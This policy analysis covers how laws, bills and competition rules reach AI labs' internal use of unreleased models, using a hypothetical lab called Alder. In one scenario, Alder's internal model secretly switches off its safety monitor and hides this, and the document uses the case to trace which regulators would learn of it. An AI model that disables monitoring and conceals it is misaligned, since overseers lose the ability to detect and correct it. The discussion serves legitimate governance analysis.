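Export controls could in principle apply inside a lab. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign employee can count as an export even if the employee works in California. It is less clear whether a foreign employee who only sends prompts to a model, without seeing its weights or code, would be receiving technology under these rules.

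Some bills in Congress would cover internal models more directly. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights, though the department would need to know which developers to ask. Kwon and Casper think the duty to hand these over arguably covers a lab that uses a model only for its own research. But the bill's ban on deploying a model without complying applies only when the model leaves "the custody of the developer", so it would not stop Alder from using the model internally.

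The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent systems. A ban on development would cover models whether or not they were released. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). That ban would target the most sensitive internal use, but officials would need some way to see what labs do internally to enforce it.

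The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House draft, would override state laws on AI development. State duties on internal use would be especially vulnerable to this, because a lab could say that a model it has never released is still in development. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### Three gaps, checked against the final laws

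Kwon and Casper reviewed the laws and bills as they stood in January 2026 and identified three gaps: their scope is unclear, assessments don't keep up as models change, and regulators lack information.

Their main complaint about the scope of the state laws is that nobody has defined "extensively". A lab can't tell whether it means fifty users, a month of daily work or control over important servers. The final New York text and the Illinois law both leave it undefined. New York's financial regulator has broad power to make rules, so it could define the word.

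The missing definition of "extensively" may matter less than Kwon and Casper suggest, because in all three states the word affects only what a lab must put in its framework. Labs must send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, however light the use. The bigger weakness in that duty is that a lab decides which assessments to make.

The second gap has hardly changed. Kwon and Casper imagine a lab that assesses an internal model in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be much more capable, but if the lab regards each change as minor, it doesn't have to report anything until the next quarterly summary. New York and Illinois kept this arrangement. An annual audit won't catch such a change quickly, although an auditor could later ask why the lab treated every step as minor. The EU's Code is better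 here because new tools or more computing power can require an updated Model Report, but the lab still judges whether a change is large enough to require one.

Illinois has done the most to address regulators' lack of information. When Kwon and Casper wrote, no state could check whether a lab's summary was accurate. From 2028, the Illinois auditor can do so, and other states can read the redacted report. Until then, officials depend largely on the lab's own account, although all three states prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Kwon and Casper compare this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work at the plant and see monitoring data as it comes in.

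To close the gaps, Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a model does, such as whether it can reach sensitive systems or does work the company relies on. Regulators would find this hard to verify from outside. A limit on the total computing power a lab uses to run a model would be easier to check, but a model that sorts invoices all day might exceed it before a dangerous one did. Kwon and Casper also suggest stopping a lab from releasing models until it complies with the rules on internal use. That would hurt a lab with a large API business far more than a $1 million fine, but it would be no threat to a lab that had stopped selling models.

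### Eight months of private use

Suppose Alder uses a new model from 1 February to 30 September 2027 to design medicines and its next public model. It does not sell access to the new model. Staff in San Francisco, New York, Chicago and Dublin use it, and Alder sends its summaries to the states at the end of March, June and September. On 10 May the safety team discovers that the model has been switching off a monitor and hiding this. The team concludes that this is a critical safety incident.

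| Who | What they would learn | When |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois | That Alder develops frontier models, but not which ones | When Alder registers for 2027 |
| California, New York and Illinois | A summary of any assessments Alder has made of catastrophic risk from internal use | End of March, June and September |
| New York and Illinois | A short description of the incident | By 13 May |
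| California | A short description of the incident | By 25 May |
| European Commission | That the model exists and how Alder assesses its risks, if Alder accepts that the AI Act applies | Probably by February |
| US federal government | Nothing that Alder doesn't volunteer or a state doesn't pass on | No fixed date |
| Illinois auditor | Perhaps nothing, because Alder stops using the model before audits begin | 2028 at the earliest |

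If the safety team had decided instead that the deception did not materially increase catastrophic risk, Alder would not have had to report it. The states might then have read about it in the June summary, depending on what Alder assessed and how much detail it included.

Alder could defend its silence to the Commission by saying that no customer uses the model, and that a medicine still years from sale doesn't yet make the model "essential" to any product. The second reason is plausible for the drug work but much weaker for the work on Alder's next public model, which Alder intends to sell. If Alder stayed silent anyway, the Commission might find only a passing reference to the model in the Model Report for one of Alder's public models.

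The states would probably learn something about Alder's work in biology, because a model that can design medicines might also help design a toxin. But Alder could discuss that danger in its summary without mentioning that it was developing its own drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration would need detailed information before Alder tested a medicine in people, but the agency reviews the medicine and might not learn much about the model. A drug company that pays for Alder's public model might not find out that Alder had been using a better one until Alder's first medicine reached clinical trials.

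## Can access duties and safety oversight work together?

A safety inspector would want fewer people to use a model that switches off its own monitor, as Alder's did in the last example, but a drug company competing with Alder would want access to it. If the law makes Alder sell the model, its dangerous abilities spread to every buyer. But if Alder has to contain the model instead, it keeps its commercial advantage and can say that it is following government orders.

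The difficult case is a model that Alder says it can use safely but others can't. The conflict doesn't arise for a model that Alder already sells to thousands of hospitals and law firms, because one more careful customer adds little risk. It also doesn't arise for a model that is too dangerous even for the team that makes Alder Code, because nobody gets a commercial advantage from it.

### Telling a safety reason from a pretext

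A lab may restrict a model for both safety and profit, and outsiders can rarely prove which mattered more, but they can more easily observe what the restriction does. Jeremy Howard objected that Anthropic had exempted itself from the limits in Fable 5, and Simon Willison objected that users couldn't see them. Both objections can serve as general tests of a restriction. Two more tests are whether it is proportionate to a measured risk and whether an outsider can check the lab's account of it.

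| Test | Fable 5's limits on building frontier models | Mythos Preview's release to chosen partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Does the limit bind the lab's own work? | No. Anthropic's staff could use the same model for AI research. | No. Staff used it widely and reported a fourfold gain in productivity. |
| Did the lab disclose it? | Yes in the system card, but at first not to the users it affected. | Yes, from the start. |
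| Is it proportionate to a measured risk? | Doubtful. Anthropic was unsure how severe the risk was. | Probably. Testers can measure hacking ability, and a filtered model went on sale two months later. |
| Can an outsider check it? | Partly. Users can now see a refusal, but not whether a blanket ban is necessary. | Partly. Partners could try the model, but the reasons for choosing them were harder to check. |

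Neither restriction meets the test of binding the lab's own work, but this matters much more for Fable 5. The danger with Mythos Preview was that strangers would use it to attack other people's software, and Anthropic's programmers don't create that danger by using it to write code. Fable 5 was restricted because people without good safeguards could use it to develop frontier AI faster, and Anthropic's own research speeds up frontier AI too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI was starting to build its successors across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that this could outrun people's ability to control it.

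Anthropic also gave up sales while it restricted Mythos Preview. Goldman notes that Fable 5 went on sale just over a week after Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares, so releasing the model was probably in the company's commercial interest at that point. Safety therefore looks like the main reason for restricting Mythos Preview, while the limits in Fable 5 look at least partly commercial.

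The tests could sometimes mislead. A lab might have a good security reason not to publish how a filter works, but it could still tell users that the filter exists and show a regulator how it works. A lab could also pass every test and still be glad that the restriction hurt its competitors, but that shouldn't count against the lab if the restriction is needed anyway.

In court, Alder would have to make its safety argument within the existing rules on refusals to deal. The tests would help a judge decide whether to believe that argument. If Alder's safety team had written before launch that outside toolmakers couldn't protect the model, and had also kept the model from Alder Code, Birch would have a hard time arguing that the refusal was a pretext.

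### The incentive not to sell

Many existing and proposed duties are tied to a model's release. The Vanderbilt neutrality rule covers models that a lab offers, and California requires a report on a model only when outsiders get access to it. A draft federal bill would require large developers to publish safety reports before deploying new frontier models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines another proposal, in which a US government body would have to evaluate each model before release.

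Each of these rules makes selling a model slightly less attractive relative to keeping it. Suppose Alder would earn $300 million a year by selling its newest model and $200 million by reserving it for Alder Code. With no duties, Alder sells the model. Now suppose treating rivals equally would cost Alder $70 million a year, and safety testing and reporting would cost $50 million.

| Rule | Alder sells the model | Alder keeps it for Alder Code |
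|---|---|---|
| No duties | $300 million | $200 million |
| Both duties apply only to models on sale | $180 million | $200 million |
| Safety duties apply to any model in use, equal treatment only to models on sale | $180 million | $150 million |

If the access and safety duties apply only to models on sale, Alder stops selling its model. Birch then loses access to it and the safety regulator can no longer oversee it, so neither duty achieves its purpose. If the safety duties apply wherever Alder uses the model, Alder can't escape them by withdrawing it from sale, and selling it is again more profitable than keeping it in-house.

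This doesn't remove the whole incentive, because Alder can still avoid the cost of equal treatment by selling to nobody, and in the example it would do so if that cost rose above $100 million. So a strict neutrality rule could backfire by discouraging sales, even alongside good safety law, and a regulator would have to keep the cost of compliance low.

Current duties probably give labs little incentive to keep models in-house, because a lab like Anthropic would lose far more in model sales than it would save by avoiding them. There is no public evidence that a lab has kept a model in-house to avoid such duties. The incentive would matter more for a model whose release was already in doubt.

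### Comparing the remedies

A legislator who wanted to help Birch without spreading dangerous abilities could combine several remedies, because most of them serve one of these aims much better than the other.

| Remedy | What it does for competition | What it does for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Published access criteria | Lets Birch apply and challenge an unfair refusal | Keeps out careless users, if the criteria are strict |
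| Secure access for outside testers | Gives independent evidence on whether Alder's safety reason is true | Finds dangers without putting the model on sale |
| Disclosure of internal use | Shows whether Alder Code runs on a better model than Birch can buy | Tells regulators what to inspect |
| Separation of the model business from its ventures | Removes Alder's main reason to favour Alder Code | Does little about a model used only for research |
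| Notification before internal use | Does little, unless the duty covers commercial uses | Gives a regulator time to act before staff rely on the model |

**Published access criteria** would suit models that go only to chosen partners. Alder might require buyers to vet their staff, keep records of every request and submit to inspections. Alder would then have to either supply Birch or explain which conditions Birch hadn't met. The team that makes Alder Code should have to meet the same conditions, which would discourage Alder from adding unnecessary ones. But Alder could still choose conditions that a large company meets easily and a start-up can't afford, such as a $5 million security certificate. A regulator would have to ask whether a cheaper condition would work as well.

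**Secure access for outside testers** comes closest to avoiding the conflict, because a tester can learn what a model does without competing with the lab. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out how this could work. The paper, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, some of them from the labs.

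Hurel and colleagues start from a stalemate in which labs restrict access because they fear leaks, and testers then lack the information to do a good job. Some tests need only "black-box" access, in which the tester sends prompts and reads the answers. Others need "white-box" access to the weights, training data and development records. The researchers distinguish six types of access, rate each against seven risks, including theft of the model, tampering, accidental leaks and access that continues after the test ends, and match safeguards to those risks. Testers should get only what each test requires, for a limited time, and the lab and the tester should each know which safeguards they are responsible for.

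Birch needs only black-box access, the shallowest kind, whereas a tester may need to see the weights. But a testing team might be ten people working for three weeks in a locked room, while Birch would send millions of requests a day for programmers Alder has never met. Birch's access is therefore riskier, mainly because many more people would use the model. Alder could reduce that risk by letting Birch's vetted staff use the model first, though this wouldn't help Birch much if Alder Code already offered the model to everyone.

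The RUSI framework has no legal force, and Google supported the project. It covers private testers and independent researchers but not government inspectors. A lab could therefore adopt every safeguard in it and still turn away a tester it expected to be critical. Somebody other than the lab would have to choose the testers if they were to check its reasons for refusing a competitor.

**Disclosure of internal use** takes little effort and would help with almost every other remedy, especially if the reports that Charnock and colleagues propose also covered commercial uses. But a report doesn't give Birch a better model or require Alder to change anything.

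If **separation** forced Alder to sell Alder Code to independent owners, Alder Code would become a third party, and supplying it with any new model would trigger the duty under California's safety law to publish a report. Today Alder can supply its own team without publishing anything. A milder version would keep Alder Code within the company but make it buy access on the same terms as Birch. That might not count as supplying a third party, and Alder Code's payments would still only move money within the same company.

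**Notification before internal use** would require Alder to tell a regulator about a new model, then wait for a fixed period before staff began relying on it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, includes a related idea, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, among its five principles for legislation. Anthropic has already adopted a short waiting period voluntarily. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. This is the first of Anthropic's limits discussed here that clearly binds its own research.

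The voluntary 14-day period is much shorter than the legal minimum for everyone that, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Amodei proposes setting at 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that, once AI is rapidly improving itself, the decisive stage is six generations of Claude away. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total between 12 and 18 months. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, so only the legal minimum would roughly achieve what he wants. These totals are generous estimates of the delay, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

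Anthropic's rule also doesn't help Birch. It covers only research on future models, so a new model could run Claude Code from its first day. A waiting period helps a regulator only if the regulator can act before it ends. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this criticism of the proposed pre-release test, in which the government evaluator couldn't block a model and the lab could release it if the evaluator missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would also struggle to act in time on notices about internal use.

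### Why labs want to coordinate

If Alder holds back a dangerous model and Cedar doesn't, Alder loses customers and the public is hardly safer. The two labs could agree to hold back dangerous models, but competition law is strictest about agreements between competitors to limit supply. If two bakers agreed to make less bread, a US court would normally find the agreement illegal without considering their reasons.

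*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes several ways labs could work together. They could test each other's models, report accidents to one another, pool computing power for safety work, set common standards, or agree to pause development if a model crosses a danger threshold. These carry very different legal risks. An agreement to pause is riskier than a warning that a certain training method made a model deceptive, because the agreement limits what each lab will produce, while the warning doesn't require either lab to sell less.

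Felstead worries that labs will avoid even harmless collaboration because they fear a lawsuit. US agencies had published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, but withdrew them in 2024. A related article in Lawfare suggests restoring and updating them, so that courts and agencies would weigh the benefits and harms of good-faith safety research instead of condemning it automatically. Congress could also copy the antitrust exemption that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks.

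Amodei brought the issue to wide attention with his September essay, which proposed three steps. First, labs would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between labs were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

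Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that OpenAI promised to match the commitment on evaluators. She also points out that Amodei wanted a US antitrust waiver and that there is nobody in Europe to ask for one. A US waiver wouldn't protect the labs from EU law, which has its own ban on anticompetitive agreements.

About a week later, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. This evidence seems thin, because two executives can publicly support the same policy without promising each other anything. But even a weak lawsuit might make a lab's lawyers wary of future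 joint meetings.

### The Banks–Schiff bill

Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Adam Schiff had proposed an exemption before Amodei's essay appeared, introducing the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on 23 July. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides led a companion bill in the House. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design* (2026) shows that each bill went to its chamber's Judiciary Committee. Neither appears to have become law by early December.

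The annual defence bill offered a faster route. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the bill earlier in the year. Congress nearly always passes that bill, so a clause in it is much more likely to become law than a separate act, if it survives the negotiations.

The sponsors present their bill mainly as a defence against Chinese labs that copy American models. Its supporters include Google and the advocacy group Encode AI. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues for the bill on the same ground, saying that US labs are not working together to stop the copying.

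The text goes well beyond that. One part protects companies that share information or provide help on listed AI security risks, including theft by hostile countries, help with weapons, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in a way that makes one of the other dangers likely. Another part protects agreements to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI. Because this includes "use", two labs could agree to restrict what their own staff do with internal models, which advocates of oversight might welcome.

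Companies that want to limit AI together must first send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction. They don't need approval and don't have to wait for an answer. If someone sues, the companies must prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk, though an insubstantial part of their action may serve another purpose. The government can also ask a court to stop an agreement that would probably increase AI security risks overall.

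Suppose Alder and Cedar both have models that are very good at hacking. They agree not to sell the models to other toolmakers, but both keep using them in their own coding tools. They could notify the Justice Department on Monday and put the agreement into effect on Tuesday. The bill keeps the notice secret, so Birch couldn't read it. If Birch found out about the agreement some other way, it could sue, and the labs would have trouble proving that safety was the agreement's only purpose while their own tools ran on the models.

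The Senate bill has another weakness that matters to companies like Birch. Its clause ruling out boycotts, price-fixing and monopolisation applies only to sharing information, not to agreements to limit AI, although a one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026) lists all three among the things that stay illegal. The sponsors may have thought the exclusive-purpose test made the clause unnecessary for those agreements. It would be safer to extend the clause to them, and to require that any limit on selling a model also apply to the labs' own commercial ventures.

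### Whether an exemption would protect the leaders

Critics doubt that the leading labs want an exemption only for safety. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Law360 reports that the companies are seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, and that the Trump administration has called this "moat-digging" (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson also questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both more safety rules and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

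An agreement to slow down could help the companies that are ahead. They could keep selling their current models with less fear that another member would overtake them, save the cost of the next training run, and use the pause to build products on their internal models. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. Karpf doesn't think the industry should police itself.

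However, a slowdown would also put the leader at a disadvantage. The lab with the best internal model gains most from using it to build the next one, and any lab outside the agreement could catch up. Anthropic has shown some willingness to accept such a disadvantage alone, since Parekh reports that it is delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic needs no exemption to delay training on its own or to invite evaluators in.

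Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption. Many wanted guidance instead, such as business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it would currently challenge a specific plan. One said that industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another, citing the Supreme Court's engineers' case, warned that agencies have neither the expertise nor clear authority to accept less competition in exchange for greater safety. The Chamber is a business lobby and published the answers without names, but it says it chose experts from across the political spectrum.

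A letter would work well for a plan to share test results, but it would reassure labs less about a joint pause because it wouldn't stop consumers from suing. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, point to the states as another option. Under long-standing US case law, private companies can escape federal antitrust liability if a state clearly adopts a policy of restricting competition and actively supervises their conduct. California could, for instance, approve a joint pause, publish its terms and end it when the danger had passed. That would take more work than receiving a secret notice, but an official would have to examine the agreement before it affected Birch.

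Congress or a state could also set the limit itself. One of the Chamber's experts preferred regulation in advance to any exemption, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public. If the law required every large lab to wait 60 days before using a new model for AI research, Alder and Cedar wouldn't need to agree with each other to wait. The law would also bind a lab that refused to join a voluntary pact, and legislators could extend it to commercial uses such as Alder Code.
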